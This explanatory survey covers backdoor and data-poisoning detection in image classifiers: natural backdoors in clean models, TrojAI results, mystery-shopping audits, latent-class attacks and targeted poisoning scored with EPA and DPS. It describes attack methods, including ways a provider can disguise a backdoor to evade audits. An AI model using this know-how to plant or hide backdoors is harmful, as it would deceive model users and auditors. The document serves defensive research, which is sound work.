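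The exercise should then be repeated with teams that know the hint, because a real attacker may learn of it and choose another target. This matters more when other targets would serve the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a car to drive past a stop sign could make the classifier output a speed limit, a warning or almost any other sign, whereas one who wants malware to pass as harmless needs the classifier to label it harmless.

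## Natural backdoors: clean models that look poisoned

Detection and false alarm rates depend on how testers label each model. They usually label a model poisoned if someone planted a backdoor in it and clean otherwise. A clean model can still have a natural backdoor, and under this labeling a detector that finds it has raised a false alarm, even though an attacker could exploit the backdoor.

### How an unattacked classifier learns a shortcut

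Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. Suppose most training pictures of cows show a pasture and few pictures of other animals do. Training then raises the "cow" logit for grass as well as for the animal, because both help predict the label. If someone later pastes a patch of grass into a picture of a dog, the network may classify the picture as "cow". A poisoned network learns to respond to a trigger, such as a yellow square, in the same way.

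If adding a small patch of grass makes a clean classifier label most images "cow", trigger inversion finds an unusually small mask for that class, and the detector flags it. The search would give the same result if an attacker had planted grass as the trigger.

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found a natural trigger in a clean ImageNet classifier they had downloaded. The trigger was a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling the eye and beak of a junco, a small bird. With the patch in the corner of hummingbird pictures, the network classified 78% of them as juncos. The planted polygons in TrojAI's Round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a detector has to search for large triggers, and it then finds more natural ones too. When Liu and colleagues let the detector ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the round's 552 clean training models.

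In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues found at least one natural backdoor in each of 56 downloaded models, and 315 in total. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of the 50,000 test pictures to a single class. Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, natural patch triggers worked on 88% of pictures on average, but warps worked on only 32%. Triggers optimised on three of the models usually worked on more than 70% of pictures when tested on other models trained on the same data, which suggests that the weaknesses come mainly from the dataset.

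The total of 315 includes some changes that can hardly be called backdoors. One kind of trigger replaces half of the image with part of an image from another class, and as one would expect, it worked almost every time.

### TrojAI's search for natural backdoors

For each round, TrojAI's testers took every team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors had misclassified. They called these models candidates. In most of the first 12 rounds, 4 to 14% of the clean test models were candidates. The table shows the rounds with image classifiers.

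| Round | Clean test models | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 11 | 108 | 1 | 1% |

Liu and colleagues' estimate for Round 2 is much higher: up to 40% of the clean training models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. But the testers counted only clean models that at least half of the best detectors wrongly flagged, and by then teams had worked on reducing false alarms.

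The testers then compared the candidates' settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In Round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out. It tended to be higher in the candidates, even though NIST had introduced adversarial training partly to reduce false alarms. With six candidates and many settings, one setting could easily stand out by chance, but the testers saw the same pattern among the text classifiers of Round 5. They also caution that a candidate is only a model that detectors often misjudge, and it may have no natural backdoor.

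To look for actual weaknesses, the testers attacked the clean and poisoned models of Round 11 with patches optimised to cause a consistent misclassification. They used patches of three sizes, placed either on the traffic sign or in the top right corner of the picture. They attacked each model five times, choosing a source class at random each time.

Large patches in the corner worked on nearly all models, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. The small patches on the sign, covering 5 to 15% of it, are more informative because they resembled the planted triggers. Their success rate exceeded 80% only on some poisoned models, where the search had often rediscovered the planted trigger. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches sent pictures to the attacker's target class. Once the testers removed patches that shared a source or target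 class with a planted trigger, none exceeded 80%, compared with nearly 100% for planted triggers, and clean and poisoned models looked alike.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are weaker than planted ones and did not distort the contest's scores, but the evidence for this is limited. Testing five randomly chosen source classes per model can easily miss the one pair of classes with a strong natural trigger. The Round 11 models also had some adversarial training, which many downloaded models lack. Because only one clean model in that round was a candidate, the testers could hardly check whether natural backdoors cause false alarms.

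In the patch tests, no traffic sign stood out as especially vulnerable. The testers studied individual classes in a separate experiment with satellite photographs. As an example of the danger, they describe training pictures in which schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do. A network may learn to associate soccer fields with schools, so an army could disguise a base by building a soccer field on it.

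The testers trained a network on more than a million satellite photographs in about 60 classes. For each class, they checked whether the error rate changed with the hour, the month, the cloud cover or the location. They measured the difference with

z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates on two groups of n and n′ pictures, such as those taken between 8 and 9 o'clock and those taken at other times, and p\* is the error rate on both groups combined. For military facilities, z was −14.3 for that hour and −15.5 for a band of longitude from about 30° to 60° east. Chance alone rarely produces values beyond ±2. The testers reported the most extreme of many possible time windows, but that alone would not produce a value as extreme as −14.3.

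A high z-score doesn't show that the weakness is large or that anyone could exploit it. The same difference in error rates gives a score ten times as high with a hundred times as many pictures. The hour may matter only because satellites pass over different countries at different times. The testers have not yet checked whether networks with high scores cause more false alarms.

### Sunglasses, hats and false alarms

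Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) report a much higher false alarm rate for their detector in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*. They trained networks to recognise 1,283 people and planted backdoors activated by sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks or fake moustaches. Like Neural Cleanse, their detector reconstructs a trigger for every class, which in this case is every person. It then pastes pictures of 50 real accessories onto faces where they best match the reconstructed trigger. If any accessory makes the network identify more than 80% of the faces as the same person, the detector flags the network.

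The detector was tested on ten clean and ten poisoned networks, with results averaged over ten repetitions. Its AUC was 0.817. At the 80% threshold, it caught 94% of the poisoned networks and identified the right target 90% of the time, but it also flagged half of the clean networks. If one network in a hundred were poisoned, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

Raj and colleagues counted these flags as false positives, but they interpret the high rate as a sign that the detector can find inadvertent backdoors. This is plausible because the detector flags a network only after an accessory has made the network misclassify most of the faces. Each false positive therefore comes with a trigger that works, at least when pasted onto a picture.

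However, the detector has 64,150 combinations of person and accessory to try, and one success is enough to cause a false alarm. Some accessories also hide much of the face. A network that must always name one of 1,283 people might give the same name to almost everyone in a mask. If a human couldn't recognise them either, the mask has removed the information the network needs. Raj and colleagues do not report which accessories caused the false alarms, so it is unclear how many this explains.

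Their examples of inadvertent backdoors come from poisoned networks. In 92% of these networks, the detector found an accessory that worked on more than 80% of faces, but its top five included an accessory of the right type and colour in only 74%. A network trained to respond to one pair of sunglasses may well respond to others. Such triggers are by-products of the attack, so they are weak evidence about clean networks.

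The experiment was also small, with five false alarms among ten clean networks, so the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 24% to 76%. A better way to test the interpretation would be to train several clean networks on the same faces and check whether the same accessory causes all of them to predict the same person. If it did, that would suggest a shortcut in the data, as in the tests by Tao and colleagues.

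### Tampering or exploitable weakness

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the purpose of the audit. Liu and colleagues want an audit to establish whether someone tampered with the model. They argue that natural triggers are inevitable when classes look alike, and that nobody should blame a model's makers for them. Users should not use a model with a planted backdoor, because it is malicious, but they can work around a natural backdoor if they know about it.

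Tao and colleagues want to find exploitable weaknesses, whatever their origin. They compare backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit whether a programmer left them by accident or on purpose. By their definition, a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary inputs, but one fixed transformation sends most inputs of some class to the attacker's target without changing what a person would see in them. *DECK* (2022), which describes a way to retrain models against triggers that alter the whole picture, also treats natural and planted backdoors alike. All six researchers who wrote *EX-RAY* also worked on the paper by Tao and colleagues, so these positions do not come from rival groups of researchers.

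The choice of labelling rule changes the labels and therefore the detector's measured accuracy. The table shows three rules applied to the 20 face-recognition networks, using the average results. The detector's output is the same in every row.

| A network should be flagged if | Should be flagged | Should pass | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone planted a backdoor | 10 | 10 | 94% | 50% | 72% |
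| someone planted a backdoor or the detector found a trigger | 15 | 5 | 96% | 0% | 97% |
| it has any backdoor, and all 20 do | 20 | 0 | 72% | – | 72% |

The 97% figure is circular because the detector's output helps determine which answers count as right, so none of its detections can count as a false alarm. An independent search for weaknesses would avoid this, but it might find one in every network, as Tao and colleagues did in all 56 of their models. There would then be no clean networks from which to calculate a false alarm rate or an AUC.

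Anyone who audits for weaknesses therefore has to decide beforehand how large a trigger may be and how often it must work. In TrojAI's patch tests, no clean model would count as weak if a small patch on the sign had to work more than 80% of the time, but some might at a lower threshold. An auditor who reports the trigger's size and success rate, along with any judgement about tampering, gives the user information about both weakness and tampering.

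The dispute can also go unnoticed. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all defences have been evaluated only on backdoored models. Because these tests include no clean models, they cannot produce the false alarms that are in dispute.

### Filtering out natural triggers

Researchers who want to detect tampering have tried to filter out natural triggers. Liu and colleagues do this after a detector has reconstructed a trigger. Their program looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between pictures of the source and target classes, also swap the network's answers. If the classes were two people who differed only in their noses, these would be the neurons that respond to noses. The program then finds the neurons that distinguish source-class pictures with the trigger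 from those without it. If the two sets overlap strongly, the program treats the trigger as natural, because it consists of ordinary differences between the classes.

On models from TrojAI's Rounds 2 to 4, among others, this removed 78 to 100% of ABS's false alarms but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* instead changes the search. In a simple linear classifier, the logit for class k is w_k · y, where y is the input and the weights w_k are a weighted sum of the class's training pictures. Suppose the search may use only inputs orthogonal to every clean picture of class k, meaning that their dot product with each picture is zero. Then w_k · y is also zero for any class without a backdoor. The target class's weights also include a poisoned picture, and the part of it that clean pictures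 cannot reproduce still gives a positive logit.

Real networks aren't linear, so the method adds a penalty when the network's internal response to the input resembles its response to the class's typical features. The auditor needs a few clean pictures of each class to identify these features.

Both filters would probably clear the cow classifier, because grass appears in ordinary pictures of cows. That suits an auditor looking for tampering, but an auditor looking for weaknesses would miss a real one. An attacker could also try to evade the filters by choosing a trigger that resembles a natural feature of the target class.

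### Why detection needs assumptions

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other pictures as cats when they added a hat. If the cats' owners had dressed them in hats instead, and the pictures and labels were the same, training would have produced the same network. No test of the data or the network could then reveal whether anyone had tampered with the data.

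Some triggers work on models that nobody has tampered with. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that adding deer antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes networks more likely to classify them as deer. Their argument is about finding poisoned pictures in a training set, but it applies at least as strongly to an auditor who has less information because they have only the finished model.

Every detector therefore relies on some assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, for example, and a hat can be large without looking suspicious. Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature as

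s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) measures how confidently the network gives the labelled answer on pictures with the feature, when k training pictures contain it. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, so they see no reason why a defence should pick out the planted one. This brings them close to the view that exploitability matters more than origin.

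Pichler and colleagues prove a more general limit. They consider a detector that must work for every possible kind of clean data and every attack whose poisoned examples differ enough from the clean ones. Even if the detector knows the exact distribution of clean data and sees the whole training set, it can keep its error rate at or below α only if the number of training examples N satisfies

N ≥ ½ ln 2α + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)))

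Here |X| is the number of possible examples, and β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ pictures. With α and β both at 10%, N would need about 3,700 digits, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. An auditor who has only the finished model cannot do better, because anyone with the training set could train the model and run the same test.

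To see why, suppose the attacker draws the poisoned pictures from a secret tenth of all possible clean pictures. Each one looks normal, so the detector could notice only that some pictures recur too often, and with so many possible pictures, practically none do. But training on these pictures would not give the network a useful trigger. The theorem covers any change to the training data, whether or not it creates a working backdoor, so it rules out a universal detector but not detectors aimed at particular kinds of attack. Pichler and colleagues point to successful detection in specific cases.

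Cryptographic theory also limits detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a malicious trainer can backdoor a model so that it looks just like an honestly trained one.

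## Mystery shopping: auditing for backdoors that natural inputs activate

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from the data alone whether an attacker or a cat's owner added the hats. An auditor who supplied the training data can avoid this problem, because any feature missing from that data must have come from someone else. This helps with semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural feature of the scene, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the picture. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) give the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. They also imagine a road-sign classifier that recognises a certain advertisement as a stop sign, so that cars might brake at unaltered billboards.

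An attacker can plant such a backdoor by relabelling a few training pictures. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this to 14 networks in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*. One network learned to classify green cars as frogs, and another to classify turn-left signs against a dark background as 20 km/h speed limits. The attacks worked 97% of the time on average. Trigger inversion is poorly suited to these backdoors because it looks for a small change to the picture, and a change of colour or background can be large. Neural Cleanse found none of the 14 target classes, and K-Arm never found the right pair of source and target classes.

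Sun and colleagues' detector, SODA, raises the value of each neuron in the last hidden layer and records how every class's logit changes. It flags a class whose pattern of changes is unlike the average pattern of the others. In a digit classifier trained to label an 8 on a blue background as a 3, class 3's pattern had a correlation of 0.45 with the other classes, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 for the rest. SODA correctly classified all 14 backdoored networks and seven clean ones.

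It did much worse when Berta and colleagues tested it on three groups of 28 CIFAR-10 models, with half of each group poisoned. It classified 15, 16 and 23 models correctly in the three groups, where guessing would get 14 on average. However, the backdoors were different, because Sun and colleagues had relabelled unusual members of a known class, while Berta and colleagues added pictures of things outside all the model's classes, such as fruit labelled as horses.

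### Ordering a model to test its maker

Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer authority that orders a model through a subcontractor, to hide its identity, and chooses the dataset, the architecture and the training settings. Nobody ever uses the model. If it passes the audit, the result applies only to that order, since a provider might recognise the test and behave honestly, or might add backdoors only to certain customers' models.

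The authority can't just retrain the model and compare weights, because two honest training runs usually produce different weights. Instead, it trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned reference models on its own machines. The clean ones differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training pictures. For each poisoned one, the authority picks a class at random and adds pictures of something outside the task to it. For CIFAR-10, these came from one of the broad groups in CIFAR-100, such as fruit and vegetables. Berta and colleagues left out the group that clean models were already most likely to assign to the chosen class, because it came closest to being a natural backdoor. The poisoned models put about 90% of the outside pictures in the attacked class, while clean models did so no more often than chance.

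### Measuring the distance between models

To compare two models on one picture, the authority takes their logits, z₁ and z₂, and computes the cosine distance

d = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

If one model's logits for a picture are (4, 1, 0) and another's are (8, 2, 0), they point in the same direction, so d is 0. If a third model's logits are (1, 5, 0), d between the first and third models is 0.57. The distance between two models is the standard deviation of d over a set of pictures, which is large if the models agree on most pictures but differ sharply on some.

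A model's score is its median distance from the clean reference models. The authority then chooses the threshold that best separates the clean and poisoned reference models, by maximising Youden's J:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

If the clean reference models score at most 0.05 and the poisoned ones at least 0.09, any threshold in between gives J = 1, and the authority takes the midpoint, 0.07. The authority would then flag an ordered model that scored 0.08. Youden's J gives both rates equal weight, so an authority that expects few poisoned models might prefer a stricter rule for flagging.

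The choice of pictures also matters. The authority can use ordinary test pictures, or test pictures altered to make the models err. Neither set is meant to contain the trigger, but poisoning can also shift the logits for other pictures. A third option is to generate pictures that might activate a backdoor. For a class y, the program starts from a training picture with internal representation h and searches for a representation ĥ that minimises

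γ × cos(h, ĥ) − p_y(ĥ)

Here p_y is the score for class y, and γ is 0.1. The first term moves ĥ away from the ordinary picture, and the second keeps it in class y. A generator network then produces a realistic picture with roughly that representation. In one model whose "horse" class also included fruit and vegetables, the pictures generated for "horse" looked like fruit.

### Accuracy across datasets and architectures

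The table shows how many of 28 models the audit classified correctly. The audit treated each model in turn as the ordered one and used the other 27 as references. Imagenette has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, Imagewoof has dog breeds, and the VGGFace2 models recognise 100 people.

| Dataset | Network | Test pictures | Altered pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
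| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 28 | 28 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt | 26 | 26 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 28 | 28 | 26 |
| Imagenette | ResNet-18 | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| Imagenette | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 28 | 28 | 26 |
| Imagewoof | ResNet-18 | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| VGGFace2 | ResNet-18 | 21 | 19 | 15 |

A result of 28 out of 28 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 88%. The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette probably also overstate the method's accuracy slightly, because Berta and colleagues used these models to choose the cosine distance and the standard deviation from 100 combinations of pictures, distances and averages. The other rows are a fairer test. The method carried over well to other architectures but less well to dogs and faces. This weakness matters less than it would for most detectors,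 since the authority can pick a task on which its audit works.

Adversarial training made the two kinds of model easier to separate, so Berta and colleagues recommend requesting it, though a provider might find the request unusual and suspect a test. It also increases the compute needed to train the reference models, and the whole pool takes about a hundred times as much as one model. The authority trains the pool only once and can reuse the threshold for as long as the task stays secret. Enlarging the pool helped little unless the pool was very small to begin with.

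### Whether the reference pool must anticipate the attack

The pool does not have to contain the provider's exact backdoor. A model's score depends only on its distance from the clean reference models, and the poisoned ones are used only to set the threshold. The audit can detect an unfamiliar backdoor if it moves the model far enough from the clean ones. In their experiments, Berta and colleagues drew the target class and the outside pictures at random for each poisoned model, so the poisoned references rarely had the same backdoor as the model under test.

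They also tested the audit against a provider who knows the method. This provider trains a clean model, copies its weights and then trains the copy on poisoned data, with a penalty for logits that differ from the original's on clean pictures. The test set had 25 clean models and 25 poisoned ones, 15 of which were disguised this way. With 28 reference models, which could include disguised ones, the audit classified 84% of the test models correctly using generated pictures and 70% using test pictures. With 180 reference models, the figures were 86% and 74%. K-Arm classified 50% of the models correctly.

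Generated pictures are therefore the safer choice against a provider who may know the method, although they did slightly worse on ordinary backdoors in adversarially trained models. In another test, a threshold set using a pool with only ordinary backdoors also worked on disguised ones, provided the authority used generated pictures.

These experiments cover a narrow range of attacks, because each added a whole group of outside pictures to a class. Relabelling a few green cars might change a model less and leave it below the threshold. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every possible set of backdoor pictures and that someone may find a better disguise.

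### Can the auditor know the recipe?

A customer who rents a provider's machines can specify the training recipe. Other services choose some settings themselves, and Berta and colleagues suggest only that the authority could find these out in some other way. If the provider trains on its own private data, the authority can't build reference models, so the audit cannot work.

If the authority has the wrong recipe, its clean reference models may differ from an honest provider's model, which could cause a false alarm. The same can happen if the provider cuts costs by training for fewer passes than agreed. Berta and colleagues reply that undertraining also harms customers and is worth detecting. That is reasonable for consumer protection, but a flag alone does not prove the model has a backdoor.

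Even a complete training recipe doesn't determine the exact weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh used the same software and random seed on three types of graphics processor and got three different networks. Computers round the result of each addition, and different processors add numbers in different orders, so tiny differences build up during training. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that outsiders often don't know all the relevant details of the hardware and software.

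Srivastava and colleagues found a way to repeat training exactly. The trainer computes at a higher precision than the model needs, rounds the intermediate results and records the direction of any rounding that might go differently on another processor. An auditor who repeats the training and follows these recorded directions gets the same weights. This worked for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, on all three processors. If the auditor's weights differ from the trainer's, the auditor can compare saved stages of the two runs by binary search and find the step where they first diverged. With 1,000 saved stages, this takes about ten comparisons.

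Repeating the training exactly would remove the need for reference models and a threshold. But the trainer has to keep the rounding records during training and later share them, along with the settings and random numbers. A mystery shopper could ask for this without attracting attention only if the provider offered it to all its customers.

### An unknown class under a known label

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, consider an auditor who has neither the training data nor the recipe. In a latent class attack, someone adds training examples of a class that the model isn't meant to recognize and gives them the label of a known class. For example, the training data for a classifier of stop, speed-limit and warning signs might also contain no-entry signs labelled as speed limits. The network then learns to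 treat no-entry signs as another kind of speed-limit sign. Tests on the three known classes won't reveal this because they don't include no-entry signs. Berta and colleagues had already poisoned their models in much the same way, although Yang and colleagues present the attack as new.

For each of the 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, Yang and colleagues relabelled the first class as the second and trained a network with the nine remaining labels. On average, the networks assigned 93.4% of new pictures from the relabelled class to the target class. The rate was 77.2% on ten classes from TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy on the known classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean networks. Some of the attack's success might occur without poisoning, since a clean network with no truck class still has to assign trucks to some class, perhaps often to cars.

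### Class subspace orthogonalization

The detector builds on class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), the penalty that *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* uses to keep a search away from the typical features of the suspected target class. Let S(x) be the output of the network's last convolutional layer for a picture x. To identify each class's typical features, the detector first learns a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for every value in S(x). It chooses the mask so that the network recognises clean pictures of the class from the features the mask keeps, but not from those it removes.

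Adding the penalty to the maximum-margin test raised its detection rate from 66% to 96% with a patch trigger, one source class and only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures poisoned. The share of clean models classified correctly rose from 86% to 96%. When the researchers tried to evade the penalty by using parts of a dog's face as the trigger for "dog", the detector still found at least 90% of the attacks.

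For latent classes, Yang and colleagues penalise resemblance to every known class, not just the suspected target. If μ_k is the average masked representation of clean pictures of class k, the penalty for an input z is

C(z) = average over all known classes k of max(0, cos(S(z), μ_k))

It is 0 if the input's representation points in the same direction as none of the known classes, even partly. The search minimises

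C(z) + βH(z), where H(z) = −Σ p_k(z) ln p_k(z)

Here p_k(z) is the score for class k, and H is the entropy of the scores, which is 0 if one class gets the whole score and about 2.2 if nine classes share it equally. The search therefore looks for an input that the network classifies confidently even though its representation matches no known class. Such an input should be hard to find in a clean model, but in a poisoned model, features of the hidden class can produce one.

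The program, LC-CSO, runs this search from 64 random starting points and discards the results that the network classifies with low confidence. Of the rest, it keeps the input with the smallest C. If that value is below a threshold, it flags the model and reports the input's class as the target. Detection depends mostly on C. With β at 0.0005, the entropy term is never larger than about 0.001, and removing it lowers the AUC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.89 to 0.85.

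| Detector | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| MM-BD | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LC-CSO | 0.89 | 0.77 |

A detection counted only if the detector also named the right target class, which may explain why Neural Cleanse scored below 0.5. Each dataset had 90 poisoned models but only ten clean ones, so the AUC of 0.77 could easily be off by 0.1. An auditor would probably still need comparable clean models to set the threshold.

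The two audits need very different things:

| | Mystery shopping | LC-CSO |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Ordered for the test | Any finished classifier |
| Training data | All of it | None |
| Training recipe | Needed | Not needed |
| Clean pictures | The task's own dataset | 30 per class |
| Reference models | 14 clean and 14 poisoned | Probably some clean ones, for the threshold |
| Names the target class | No | Yes |

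Like mystery shopping, *CLIP-Inspector* audits outsourced training. It needs only the model's weights and 1,000 unlabelled pictures, but it searches for an added perturbation, which a latent class attack doesn't use. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same models.

LC-CSO can also produce a picture of what the hidden class might look like. To avoid meaningless fine detail, it builds the picture from waves and suppresses the shortest ones. When aeroplanes were the hidden class, the pictures often contained cross shapes like a fuselage and wings, and for ships they contained triangles like sails. But Yang and colleagues knew which class they had hidden, and an auditor who didn't might find the pictures harder to interpret.

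## Targeted poisoning: finding the inputs that are easiest to attack

A trigger or a hidden class affects many pictures, so a detector has something to search for. Targeted poisoning affects only one unaltered picture of the attacker's choice. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a luggage scanner. The attacker wants the scanner to classify one bag as safe and can slightly alter a few of the scanner's training pictures. A person who checks the training set finds every label correct. The trained classifier does well on test pictures but wrongly classifies the attacker's bag as safe.

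An auditor has no trigger to reconstruct and cannot try every possible picture of a bag. A misclassified picture would not prove an attack, because clean networks also make mistakes. For example, those trained on CIFAR-10 misclassify about 17% of the cat pictures and 14% of the dog pictures in the test set.

NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". The protections it lists apply before or during training, such as controlling access to the data, recording where the data came from, removing suspicious examples, and using differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the model. When Geiping and colleagues tested such defences on CIFAR-10, filters found poisoned pictures little better than guessing. Differential privacy brought the attack success rate below 15% only when it also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage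 points. A newer method, *SAGE* (2026), uses verified examples to clean the training data, so an auditor who has only the finished model cannot use it. That auditor can still ask which inputs would be easiest to attack, and towards which classes.

### What an average success rate hides

Geiping and colleagues developed gradient matching, an attack that slightly alters correctly labelled training pictures so that learning from them also moves the network towards the attacker's answer on a target picture. They measured its success by choosing ten target pictures at random, training eight networks for each and averaging the results.

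Early results suggested that average success rates hide large differences between inputs. Shafahi and colleagues found that their attack worked on 53% of randomly chosen pictures of planes, but on 70% of the 50 plane pictures that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence.

Xu, Lu and colleagues studied these differences systematically in *Not All Samples Are Equal* (2025), which they revised and republished under a new title in September 2026. They used gradient matching to attack each of the first 100 planes in the CIFAR-10 test set nine times, once for each of the other classes. Each attack altered 1% of the training pictures, and they trained eight networks on each poisoned set.

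The attack's success rate averaged 78.94% over the 900 combinations of plane and target class, but this average describes few individual planes well. The attack worked on all eight networks in 58.67% of the combinations, and on at most three in 17.44%.

These rates apply to an attacker who knows the clean training set, the network's design and the training procedure. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, poisoned images made with a ResNet-18 network worked 45% of the time on other ResNet-18 networks, but only 8% on VGG11 networks.

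### Scoring a picture by the answers during training

Xu and colleagues suspected that pictures which are hard to classify are easy to poison. To measure how hard a picture is, they train several networks on clean data and record each network's answer after every pass through the data. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of these answers that are correct:

EPA = (1 / MN) × Σₘ Σₙ 1{fₘₙ(x) = y}

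Here x is the picture and y is its true class. M is the number of training runs, N is the number of passes in each run, and fₘₙ(x) is the model's prediction for x in run m after pass n. 1{...} equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, and the two sums add these values over all runs and passes.

Suppose an auditor trains three networks for five passes each and records their answers on one picture of a stop sign:

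| Pass | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| 2 | Stop | Speed limit | Stop |
| 3 | Stop | Stop | Speed limit |
| 4 | Stop | Speed limit | Stop |
| 5 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Nine of the 15 answers are "stop", so the EPA is 9/15, or 0.6. All three networks classify the sign correctly at the end of training, so testing only the finished networks would not reveal the earlier errors.

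EPA requires the picture's true class, which a defender may not know. The revised paper therefore adds the dominant prediction score (DPS), which is the share of answers that went to the most common class:

DPS = the maximum over all classes k of (1 / MN) × Σₘ Σₙ 1{fₘₙ(x) = k}

The most common answer for the stop sign is "stop", so its DPS is also 0.6. If the picture had shown a speed-limit sign, only five of the same 15 answers would have been correct, so the EPA would have been 0.33, but the DPS would still have been 0.6.

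EPA can never be higher than DPS, so a picture with a low DPS always has a low EPA. A high DPS is less informative, because the networks may have been consistently wrong. This was rare on CIFAR-10. Among the fifth of test pictures with the highest DPS, the networks' most common answer was correct for 99.55%, compared with 80.24% for all 10,000 test pictures.

### How well the scores predict an attack

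For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, measuring EPA over 100 training runs of 40 passes each. They attacked every picture towards all nine other classes and trained eight networks for each picture and target class, for 72,000 results in total. The attack succeeded in 47% of attempts on planes with a high EPA and 94% of attempts on planes with a low one. It succeeded in 22% of attempts on one car with an EPA of 0.999, 90% on another with an EPA of 0.68, and 99% on a third with an EPA of 0.03.

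Some of the successes on low-EPA pictures may have needed no attack, because clean networks already misclassify many of these pictures. But the gap also appeared in planes that clean networks classified correctly with more than 98% confidence. Attacks meant to get these planes classified as birds succeeded 47% of the time for planes with an average EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time for those with an average of 0.925. The final confidence was slightly higher in the second group, so it would not have identified the more vulnerable planes.

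EPA predicts success less well when the attack is strong enough to work on nearly every picture. With 1% of the training pictures altered, gradient matching succeeded on 96% of high-EPA dog pictures and 99% of low-EPA ones. With 0.1% altered, the rates were 26% and 66%. On CIFAR-10, however, a larger share of poison did not remove the difference between pictures. Raising the share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on the ten pictures with the highest EPA only from 64% to 73%.

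Comparing the extremes also makes EPA look more useful than it is for a typical picture. In a random sample of 200 planes, the success of gradient matching had a correlation of −0.14 with EPA and −0.10 with DPS, so EPA accounted for only about 2% of the variation in success. Both scores predicted success better for bullseye polytope, an attack that surrounds the chosen picture with poisoned ones in the network's internal representation. Those correlations were −0.51 for EPA and −0.39 for DPS.

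The table compares pictures with high and low EPA in other settings. Feature collision, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, gives a poisoned picture nearly the same internal representation as the chosen picture.

| Data and network | Attack | Success, high EPA | Success, low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, only last layer retrained | Feature collision | 1% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, only last layer retrained | Bullseye polytope | 50% | 95% |
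| CIFAR-10, VGG-13, towards "bird" | Gradient matching | 22% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13, towards "bird" | Bullseye polytope | 0% | 66% |
| TinyImageNet, 2025 version | Gradient matching | 19% | 81% |
| TinyImageNet, 2026 version | Gradient matching | 66% | 25% |

In the tests that retrained only the last layer, Xu and colleagues used only pictures that every clean network classified correctly by the end of training, so the large differences in those tests cannot come from pictures that the networks already got wrong.

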